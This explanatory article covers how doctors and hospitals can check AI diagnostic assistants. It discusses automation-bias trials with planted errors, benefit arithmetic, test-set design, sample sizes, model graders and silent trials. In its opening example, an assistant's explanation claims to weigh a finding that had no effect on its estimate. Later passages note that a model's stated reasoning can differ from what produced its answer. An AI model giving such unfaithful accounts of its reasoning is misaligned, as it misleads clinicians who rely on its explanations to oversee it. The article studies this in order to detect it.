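The woman with the possible clot in one subsegmental branch had a 10% chance of a pulmonary embolism by her doctor's estimate, which the assistant raised to 95%. Suppose that, according to its explanation, the assistant allowed for the small size of the vessel. The doctor doubts this because in PIOPED II only 25% of positive scans were right when the clot was in such a small branch, compared with 97% when it was in a main or lobar artery.

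She pastes the case into three new conversations, without the assistant's earlier answer. She keeps one copy unchanged to see how much the answer varies on its own, and changes only the CT result in the other two. Before reading the replies, she writes down what she expects. The assistant's figures in this example are invented.

| CT result in the request | What she expects | Assistant's probability |
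|---|---|---|
| Possible clot in one subsegmental branch (unchanged) | Close to the first answer | 93% |
| No clot in any vessel | About 2% to 4% | 5% |
| Clot in a main pulmonary artery | Much higher odds than for the small branch | 97% |

The assistant clearly uses the scan, because its estimate drops sharply when the clot is removed. But the clot's position has little effect on the estimate. In odds, 95% is 19 to 1 and 97% is about 32 to 1, less than a twofold difference, whereas the two PIOPED II figures differ almost a hundredfold. The assistant's 95% and 97% are also no further apart than its two answers to the unchanged case. There is no sign that the small vessel lowered the estimate, whatever its role in the explanation.

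Running the unchanged copy is worth the extra few seconds because, without that comparison, a doctor could mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a finding. When Bolla and colleagues merely reworded their questions, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer about 16% of the time.

The check can show whether one result affects the answer in this case and expose an explanation that gives weight to something the assistant ignored. It can't prove an explanation faithful, because a model may respond correctly to a finding and still give a false account of why. If the answer doesn't change, the other findings may have been enough to support the diagnosis. The check also can't show that the diagnosis is right or that the assistant will handle the next patient's case the same way.

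The altered case must still make medical sense. If the doctor changes a report to show no clot but leaves in a note that the radiologist phoned about one, she is instead testing how the assistant handles an error in the record. She should delete the altered copies afterwards, or at least keep them out of the patient's notes.

If a clinician suspects that an opinion influenced the answer, she can delete the opinion instead of changing a test result. For example, if the diagnosis consistently changes when she removes a referring doctor's guess, and the original explanation never mentioned that guess, she has good evidence that the explanation left out something that mattered.

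## Making the final judgement with the assistant's advice in view

An assistant may pass all of these checks and still rank a different diagnosis above the doctor's. The doctor then has to decide how much weight to give its advice. She may follow advice that is wrong, a tendency called automation bias, or reject advice that is right. Guarding against the first mistake can make the second more common, and trials with doctors have found many cases of both.

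### Planted errors

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a written case from a trial in Pakistan, in which researchers had planted an error in the AI's advice. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened over the day, and blood antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, and supported this with an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, that the doctors had never received.

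*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a mid-2025 trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, now an old model, as well as their usual reference works. Half received recommendations without errors. For the other half, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors.

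Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored its differential, its evidence for and against, and its next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. Scores for the leading diagnosis alone fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. A reasonable alternative earned half marks on this measure, according to the trial's entry on MedPath.

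The averages understate the gap on the flawed cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three intact cases, the gap on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors didn't affect the others, the gap among those who consulted it was about 40 points.

But only part of the gap is harm from the errors. The comparison group had correct advice on the same cases, so the rest is help that the other group missed. Separating the two would take a third group with no AI. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, AI-trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one, according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). Doctors who got wrong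 advice half the time may therefore still have done better than doctors with no advice, although comparing scores across trials is unreliable.

The trial also can't show whether the course protected anyone, because everyone took it. A useful assistant should be wrong much less than half the time, which would do less damage on average but give doctors fewer chances to notice that the assistant makes mistakes. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Anyone who looked for the electromyogram would have found that it didn't exist, but a real assistant's error may be based on findings that are all in the record.

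### Advice that is worse than none

An earlier American experiment did have an unaided baseline but tested a different kind of AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI and others with a program's predictions, some of which were systematically biased. About half also saw an explanation that marked the areas of the chest X-ray the program had used.

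Jabbour and colleagues report that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw ordinary predictions with explanations, but fell 11.3 points below it when the predictions were biased. The explanations did little to prevent the loss. This is direct evidence that bad advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice. It is weaker evidence about explanations from a language model, because the explanations in this study were marked patches on X-rays, which contain no argument that a doctor could dispute.

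Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

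Real patients have also received the wrong treatment this way. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

### Trials of doctors with ordinary AI advice

Most trials use whatever advice the AI gives, right or wrong. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) let half of 50 physicians use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. The trial is now mostly of historical interest, because the model is old and 32% of the participants were using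 generative AI for the first time.

Several of the same researchers then changed how doctors and GPT-4 worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, and criticise both. Some of the 70 doctors saw GPT-4's analysis before answering, while others answered first and could then revise. Both groups scored higher than doctors with conventional resources. Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the gain, because GPT-4 alone did about as well as before on the same cases. But only 8% of these doctors were new to generative AI, so greater experience may explain part of it.

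In the nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult kidney cases. One group could revise its answers after seeing a fixed suggestion from GPT-5. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. In some of these, a program based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the program.

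The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that holds the European certification required for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three published cases of rheumatic disease. Physicians with the system averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others, but were no more accurate.

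| Trial | What the score measures | Doctors with AI | Doctors without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 75% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in top three | 57.5% | 37.2% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in top three | 74.6% | 62.3% | – |
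| ALLIANCE | Leading diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |

Much of the pattern depends on which resources the doctors without AI could use. In the nephrology and Spanish trials, they had no reference works, and the AI groups did clearly better. In ALLIANCE and the trial by Goh and colleagues, the doctors without AI could look things up, and AI made no measurable difference to accuracy. The AI-first group in the trial by Everett and colleagues is the exception. It beat doctors with conventional resources by 9.9 points.

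The gain for doctors who answered first in that trial is less certain, because they looked at every case twice and might have improved without the AI. In ALLIANCE, the share of correct leading diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% after doctors consulted the AI, but it rose about as much, from 23.3% to 35.0%, after the others consulted their usual sources, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

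Doctors in these trials also rejected a lot of good advice. In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong, but doctors corrected only 85 of those answers. This isn't enough reason for doctors to simply defer to the AI, because each written case came with tidy information about a single disease. But a doctor who treats every disagreement as the assistant's mistake will miss diagnoses she could have made.

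A doctor's confidence is a poor guide to which advice to accept. In ALLIANCE, doctors in the AI group were on average 39% confident and 22% accurate before using the system, and 57% confident and 33% accurate afterwards. Their overconfidence therefore grew from 17 percentage points to 24.

### Working out the net benefit

Whether an assistant helps overall depends on how often it is right, how much doctors gain when it is, and how much they lose when it isn't. If *r* is the share of cases in which its advice is right, *G* the average gain in accuracy in those cases and *L* the average loss in the others, then

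net benefit = *r* × *G* − (1 − *r*) × *L*,

and the assistant breaks even when *r* = *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With the gain of 4.4 points and loss of 11.3 that Jabbour and colleagues found, the advice has to be right about 72% of the time to break even. The true figure is probably lower, because the ordinary predictions were sometimes wrong too, which reduced the gain. An assistant that is right in 90% of cases would add 2.8 points. But if it is right only 60% of the time when test results conflict, the doctor would lose 1.9 points in those cases, even though the assistant helps overall.

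A more accurate assistant can do more harm when it is wrong, because doctors may stop checking it. In the invented example below, doctors working alone would diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients correctly. Their mistakes are independent of the assistant's.

| | Less accurate assistant | More accurate assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | 85% | 95% |
| Doctor wrong, assistant right | 170 | 190 |
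| Doctor accepts the correction | 50% | 70% |
| **Diagnoses corrected** | **85** | **133** |
| Doctor right, assistant wrong | 120 | 40 |
| Doctor gives way | 10% | 60% |
| **Correct diagnoses lost** | **12** | **24** |

The more accurate assistant has a net gain of 109 diagnoses (133 corrected − 24 lost), compared with 73 (85 − 12) for the less accurate one. But it also causes twice as many correct diagnoses to be lost. If the corrected diagnoses are mostly of mild diseases and the lost ones are of dangerous diseases, each loss might count six times as much as each correction. The less accurate assistant then has a small net benefit (85 − 72 = 13), and the more accurate one does net harm (133 − 144 = −11).

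These figures assume that trust rises faster than accuracy, which none of these trials tested. But they show why a hospital needs to know more than the average score. It also needs to know how often doctors abandon correct diagnoses, and which ones they abandon.

Few trials report clearly how often AI advice improves or worsens doctors' decisions. Everett and colleagues scored final diagnoses and next steps out of four, before and after doctors saw the AI's second opinion. The score rose in 52 cases, by 102 points in all, and fell in 12, by 13 points. The net gain was large, but the scores don't show whether a lost point meant a slightly worse choice of test or a missed emergency.

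Bentegeac and colleagues report that only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all the answers that were correct at the start, including those for which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor. If so, the rate of such changes must be higher among doctors who saw wrong advice.

### Who should answer first

Bihorac cites a review by Brode in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that recommends forming an opinion before consulting AI. The trials don't clearly show that this improves accuracy. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall score between doctors who formed their own opinion first and those who saw the AI's analysis first, though their trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. On final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

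However, the doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, so its second opinion wasn't independent. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. The trial therefore didn't test the safer arrangement, in which the doctor and the AI write their lists separately.

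The nephrology trial came closer, because GPT-5's suggestion was the same whatever the doctor had answered. It had no AI-first group for comparison, but it showed a possible drawback of having doctors answer first. Doctors who knew a suggestion was coming got 25.4% of cases right on their own, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. They may have tried less hard, or the groups may have differed in some other way. Either way, doctors get little protection from listing their own diagnoses first if they do it only as a formality.

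Bihorac also describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first didn't improve their overall accuracy.

The third option is to show suggestions during the consultation. In the Spanish trial, this lengthened consultations by 10.7%. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Automation bias may explain the 17-point difference, but the trial had so few doctors that the difference could be due to chance. Counting every shared error as automation bias would greatly exaggerate the problem, because doctors often made the same error without seeing the suggestion.

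The better reason for doctors to write their own list of diagnoses first is that it keeps their opinion separate from the assistant's, so any disagreement between the two is informative. Reading the assistant's list first is defensible when the case is urgent and the doctor has few ideas.

### Making disagreement visible

Suppose, using invented figures, that only two diagnoses are possible, the doctor picks the right one 70% of the time and the assistant 80%, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 62% of cases, and their shared answer will be right in 90% of those cases. In the other 38%, where they disagree, the assistant will be right 63% of the time and the doctor 37%. Neither is reliable enough there to settle a serious case, so these patients most need another test or another doctor's opinion.

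Agreement is worth less if the two tend to make the same mistakes, as the Spanish result suggests they do.

Software can draw attention to disagreement. The system used by Everett and colleagues listed all the diagnoses in a table, showing who had suggested each one and the evidence for and against it. The system failed to display the table in 10% of the cases in which the doctor answered first. Both groups could see the table, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

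*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a simpler signal. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

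The result is encouraging, but the physicians saw both cues together, so either could have caused the improvement. The study may also overstate how well the traffic light catches errors, because the researchers planted errors in only one model's advice and the other three were unlikely to make the same ones. When several models misread a difficult case in the same way, the light will be green even though their advice is wrong.

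Another approach is to make the doctor consider an alternative, though listing some may not be enough. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with images. One group worked alone, and three others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with working alone, but the single diagnosis and the ranked list made no significant difference.

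When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. With the other two formats, they repeated wrong advice in 25% to 31% of cases. Perhaps a list looks as if someone has already weighed the alternatives. But GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in different formats, and radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes without its advice. Its step-by-step advice was also right more often than the top diagnosis on its list (80% against 65%). When Spitzer and colleagues analysed only the cases on which all formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant advantage for the step-by-step format.

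None of these trials isolates the effect of requiring doctors to argue for an alternative diagnosis. But naming the strongest alternative, as in the checklist before closing, at least takes more thought than reading a list.

### Settling a disagreement

Suppose the woman with the possible clot in her lung has an ultrasound that shows no clot in her leg veins. A second radiologist thinks the mark on the CT scan is blurring from her breathing. Her doctor writes down that an embolism is now unlikely. Given all the findings in a new conversation, the assistant still ranks embolism first and recommends blood thinners.

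The doctor first looks up every finding the assistant cites. All are real, but the assistant relies on the first radiologist's report and doesn't mention the second. She then asks which single finding separates the two opinions. It is the mark on the scan, so arguing further about the chest pain won't help.

Next she compares the probability of an embolism with the treatment threshold, because blood thinners can cause serious bleeding and an untreated embolism can kill. If the result depends on how one reads the scan, she asks a chest radiologist to look at it that day, without revealing her conclusion or the assistant's. She records both opinions, her decision and her reason.

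These checks take time, and people probably skip them when they are a lot of work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that automation bias increases as advice becomes harder to verify. An assistant that links each claim to the original result therefore makes a careful decision easier.

### What trainees learn

A doctor needs diagnostic skill to notice that an assistant is wrong, and trainees may not develop that skill if the assistant does the diagnosing. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model got 77.5% of leading diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In one of the cases, the figures were 85.3% and zero. These results don't show how well the students who used the model would later diagnose without it.

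In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 novice medical students and found that misleading AI explanations reduced their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. A model's stated reasoning may differ from the process that produced its answer, so a student who studies that reasoning may learn a good argument without learning how to find the diagnosis.

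A trial of fourth-year students in China measured their performance after they lost access to AI tools. According to Bihorac, one AI gave answers on request, and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week later, 24.6% of those who had started with the questioning AI alone solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. This suggests that students learn more from questions than from answers, but it doesn't suggest that answers leave them worse off than working without AI. The test was a single case, and the analysis included only 389 of the 496 students who had entered the trial.

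The evidence that qualified doctors are losing skill is weaker in these sources and consists mostly of concern. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. They typically formed their own view first and then used AI to check it. They also worried about losing skills, and three admitted that its answers had strongly influenced them. Interviews can't show whether their diagnoses got worse. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes self-ratings from a year-long survey of 372 senior medical students, but self-ratings can't show whether diagnoses got worse either.

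The Chinese trial's results support teaching with an assistant that asks about the findings before it offers a diagnosis. Before either of them opens the assistant, a supervisor can similarly ask the trainee for a differential diagnosis and the finding that fits it least well. Having the trainee regularly work through cases without AI would show whether their own diagnoses are improving.

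## Testing an assistant before it is used on patients

The checks described so far protect one patient at a time, and only if the doctor has time for them. Before doctors use the assistant, a hospital has to decide whether to accept it, and it can't rely on published research for this. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a review that found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used real patients' data, and 19 were prospective randomised trials.

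### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

Vendors tend to quote how often an assistant names the correct final diagnosis in complete cases. In these cases, somebody has already ordered the test that settled the diagnosis, so the evidence usually no longer conflicts. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that clinicians have already selected and organised the facts. Even the triage notes in the Boston emergency study were doctors' summaries, not patients' own accounts.

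Cases with conflicting results are also too few to affect an average score much. Suppose a test has 950 ordinary cases and 50 conflicting ones (invented figures). One assistant gets 96% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the conflicting ones right, and another gets 94% and 80%. Their overall scores are 93.2% and 93.3%, although the second gets twice as many of the conflicting cases right, and those are where doctors most need help.

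A better public benchmark wouldn't remove the need for a local test. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* cites research in which exam results only weakly predicted a model's success on real cases, and the ranking of models could even reverse. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that a benchmark rests on some assumptions that no benchmark can check, such as how closely its score tracks patient outcomes.

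### Building the test set from local records

Three kinds of past case test behaviour under conflict:

- Cases with documented discordant results, such as a scan and a biopsy that disagreed, or two radiologists' different readings of one scan.
- Cases with two confirmed diseases, each confirmed by its own test and not just by a billing code.
- Cases in which doctors later overturned the first diagnosis. Readmissions, autopsies and quality reviews are good places to look.

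The hospital should add a random sample of ordinary patients, including some with nothing serious, to measure false alarms. It should report each group's results separately, because a set chosen for difficulty can't show the assistant's average performance. In the Johannesburg study by Bassett and colleagues, the ward doctors and all the models scored lower on the 161 cases chosen for disagreement than on the 139 chosen largely at random. Choosing cases by disagreement misses those in which doctors and models made the same mistake, which is a good reason to include overturned diagnoses.

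Each record should stop at the moment of decision, because a later entry, such as a drug order "for endocarditis", would reveal the diagnosis. Whoever prepares the records should leave abbreviations and gaps as they are, and keep patients whose essential tests are missing, since these cases show whether the assistant notices the omission.

A model may have seen published cases in training, which is another reason to test it on local records. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* avoided this problem by using cases written from scratch, but invented cases are likely to be tidier than real ones. The hospital's contract should forbid the vendor to train on the test cases. It is also wise to hold half of them back, because if the vendor adjusts its prompt after seeing the failures, only the unseen half will still be a fair test.

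### Five paired tests

In a paired test, the assistant receives a case and an altered copy in separate conversations. The table uses the case of the man with the fever, whose blood cultures grew bacteria and whose heart scan showed a growth on a valve.

| Test | Change to his case | Good response | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the findings | Cultures come before the history; all dates stay | Same ranking | Share of cases whose leading diagnosis changes, minus the share that changes when the same text is run twice |
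| Reverse the pivotal result | Cultures and heart scan are normal | Endocarditis falls but stays listed | Share of pairs with an acceptable answer to both versions |
| Add one contradicting result | A second heart scan shows no growth | Endocarditis stays first, and the answer mentions the conflict | Share of cases that keep the true diagnosis, and how far its probability falls |
| Withhold the decisive results | Cultures are pending; no heart scan yet | "Not yet", with a request for both | Share of abstentions here and on the full case |
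| Remove the correct diagnosis | The only options are leukaemia, arthritis and lymphoma | None of these fits | Share of cases in which the assistant rejects the list |

Before running the tests, a clinician should check that each altered case still makes medical sense and write down which answers are acceptable. The real patient's outcome no longer determines the right answer once the evidence has been changed. A man with normal cultures and a normal scan could still have endocarditis, so the assistant's answer should be compared with what experts think the altered evidence supports.

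The last two tests check for the faults that Feng et al. and Handler et al. found to be common. The assistant's answers in both tests must be compared with its answers on the intact case, because an assistant that always abstained would score perfectly on both tests but be useless.

### Scoring the answers

The most important measure is whether the true diagnosis stays on the assistant's list at every stage. Results for dangerous diseases should be reported separately, because an overall average can hide failures on them. *A rubric landscape* describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the safety-critical ones. An assistant that makes a dangerous omission should therefore fail the whole case, however good the rest of its answer is.

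The hospital also has to decide beforehand how to score diagnoses that are close but not exact, as the scoring of Rao's 21 models showed. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* counted only exact matches as correct, although a broader diagnosis could still have sent a patient to the right specialist.

Testers can measure calibration by grouping the assistant's diagnoses by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. If it was about 90% confident in 50 diagnoses and 35 were right, its true accuracy at that confidence level is probably between 55% and 82%, so it is overconfident. With 7 right out of 10, the range would be 35% to 93%, so the stated 90% could still be accurate.

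Testing an assistant's stability requires running each case several times, say five, because a doctor will usually ask only once. An assistant that omits endocarditis in one run out of five may look faultless in a single run. Stable answers aren't necessarily trustworthy, though. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a ChatGPT model gave highly reproducible predictions of a complication of brain haemorrhage, but its confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

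### How many cases are enough

If an assistant fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A test without failures excludes a given failure rate with 95% confidence if an assistant with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. After *n* cases without a failure, the highest rate still possible is about 3/*n*. An assistant with no failures in 60 cases could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 5%, or one patient in 20. Excluding a rate of 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure.

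Requiring a perfect record also excludes many good assistants. The last column below shows the chance that an assistant will pass if its true failure rate is a fifth of the limit.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed to exclude 5% | Cases needed to exclude 1% | Chance that a good assistant passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

The hospital must choose its row before the test. Otherwise it can keep adding cases until the assistant passes.

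Small pilots can miss even common faults. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 visits to 16 Kenyan clinics and found that the system gave actively harmful advice in 115 of the visits (7.8%). At that rate, a pilot of 20 cases would have about a one in five chance of including no harmful advice.

Testers need to seek out cases of rare diseases, because an ordinary sample of patients may include too few to show how well an assistant detects them. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI systems on 120 patients at a Turkish lung clinic. Only three had lung cancer according to the reference diagnosis, and ChatGPT-5.2 identified none of them. But a system that detects 63% of lung cancers would still miss three in a row 5% of the time.

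Testing an assistant on five altered copies of each of 60 cases gives 300 answers, but answers to copies of the same case are related, so they carry less information than answers to 300 separate cases. If their correlation is 0.5 (an invented figure), the 300 answers carry about as much information as answers to 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 separate cases. A hospital with too few suitable patients can pool cases with other hospitals or accept a looser limit, as long as it states which limit it has tested.

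### Comparing two versions on the same cases

When two versions answer the same cases, the informative cases are those that only one gets right. Suppose the old version gets 150 of 200 right and the new one 162 (invented figures):

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 142 | 8 |
| **Old version wrong** | 20 | 30 |

If the versions were equally good, each of the 28 cases where they differ would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would then occur about 3.6% of the time, so the new version is probably better. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Treating the two scores as if they came from different patients would raise the figure to 15% and hide the improvement. Bektaş Aksoy and colleagues lost information this way when they compared their three systems using a chi-square test, which doesn't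 account for the systems being tested on the same cases.

Doctors should still read the eight cases that the new version lost, because two missed heart attacks could outweigh 20 corrected rash diagnoses. An equal score would not prove that the new version is safe either. If each version had won 14 of the 28 cases, the new one could still be about five percentage points worse.

The test also assumes that each case counts only once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had two clinicians compare an ordinary model's answers with those of a deliberately misdirected version. Excluding ties, the clinicians preferred the ordinary model by 50 to 20, which chance would produce about once in 2,300 tries. But both clinicians judged the same cases, so cases were counted twice. On the cases where they agreed, the split was 20 to 6, which chance would produce about once in 110 tries. The preference is still clear,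 but the evidence for it is weaker.

### Setting the reference when experts disagree

A biopsy, an autopsy or the later course of the illness is a better reference than expert opinion, but for many patients none of these establishes the diagnosis. Bassett and colleagues had two specialists study each case separately and then agree on a diagnosis. Bektaş Aksoy and colleagues asked three lung specialists, accepted any diagnosis that at least two of them shared, and planned to exclude patients without a majority.

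Excluding cases on which experts disagree makes scoring easy, but it removes the cases a hospital most needs to test. It is better to keep them in a separate group and record every diagnosis the experts consider defensible. If the experts still disagree after discussion, the right answer for the assistant may be to name both diagnoses and the test that would distinguish them.

Experts should set the reference diagnoses before seeing the assistant's answers. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, the three intensive-care specialists who set the reference diagnoses never saw the models' output, and the statisticians didn't know which answers matched until the data were final. Bassett and colleagues showed the panels' and the models' diagnoses to senior doctors, who settled 20 cases on which the two disagreed most. The researchers take the outcome as evidence that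 the models together beat the panels, but this evidence is weak because the cases were few and extreme, and the models' answers could have swayed the senior doctors.

Agreement between experts also needs a correction for chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

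Kappa is zero for those two graders. The clinicians in the study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues agreed on 58% of their judgements, which gives a moderate kappa of 0.43.

### Using a model as the grader

Testing an assistant on hundreds of cases, each with altered copies and repeated runs, produces more answers than doctors can mark, so hospitals will be tempted to have another model mark them. In a study by Bassett and colleagues, the three models used as graders at first scored answers about one point lower than specialists did on a five-point scale. None scored its own diagnoses more generously. After correction, the models' grades matched the specialists' average. Even before correction, their diagnosis scores correlated more closely with the specialists' scores (0.68) than a second human panel's did (0.40), though that panel marked only 30 answers.

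*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a grader that succeeds in one hospital system may do worse in another. *A rubric landscape* cites an audit of 21 grading models in which raw agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 33 to 41 percentage points. Some graders gave consistent marks that depended heavily on the order of the answers. A grader may also miss the same errors as the assistant. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange says that using AI to check AI means "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them".

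Doctors should mark a random sample themselves, including answers that the grader passed. If the grader catches only 80% of real failures, finding none in 300 cases rules out a failure rate above about 1.25%, not 1%. Yes-or-no questions, such as "Is endocarditis on the list?", are easier to answer reliably than overall quality is to judge. For dangerous diseases, doctors should read every answer.

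### The silent trial

An assistant that does well on old records may still fail on current patients. A silent trial checks for this by running the assistant on current patients while hiding its output from the staff who treat them. *The silent trial* describes an AI model (not a language model) for kidney obstruction in infants whose area under the curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the affected side and the image format had all changed. After the developers addressed these changes, the figure rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

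Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, report a silent trial of a system that weighs competing diagnoses, using a language model only to find the evidence in patients' notes. It ran in two emergency departments in San Diego for six weeks in 2024 and covered 754 visits. An existing program gave each patient an hourly risk score for sepsis. High scores triggered an alarm directly. For uncertain scores, the system worked as follows:

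1. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that is now old and weak, searched the notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that can resemble it. It ran three times for each sign, and the majority answer counted.
2. A separate calculator used Bayes's theorem to rank the 19 conditions.
3. The system raised an alarm if severe sepsis was in the top five and the notes suggested a bacterial infection. Nurses never saw the alarm.

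| | Sepsis detected | Flagged patients who had sepsis | False alarms per 100 patient-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records, risk score alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 3.7 |
| Old records, with language model | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.87 |
| Silent trial, risk score alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 3.4 |
| Silent trial, with language model | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.86 |

The results held up on live, sometimes unfinished notes, which is what a hospital runs a silent trial to find out. But the counting rules favored the system. Sepsis could trigger an alarm by ranking as low as fifth among the possible diagnoses, yet an alarm for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. The trial also left out patients whose risk score never exceeded 0.5, so the true detection rate may be lower. Two authors reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection, but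 they report no such review of the missed cases.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer compared the system's output with the findings of clinicians on site. No formal guidelines exist yet, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), though an international project called CANAIRI is preparing some. In the United States, the ethics board must decide whether the system counts as a medical device, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains.

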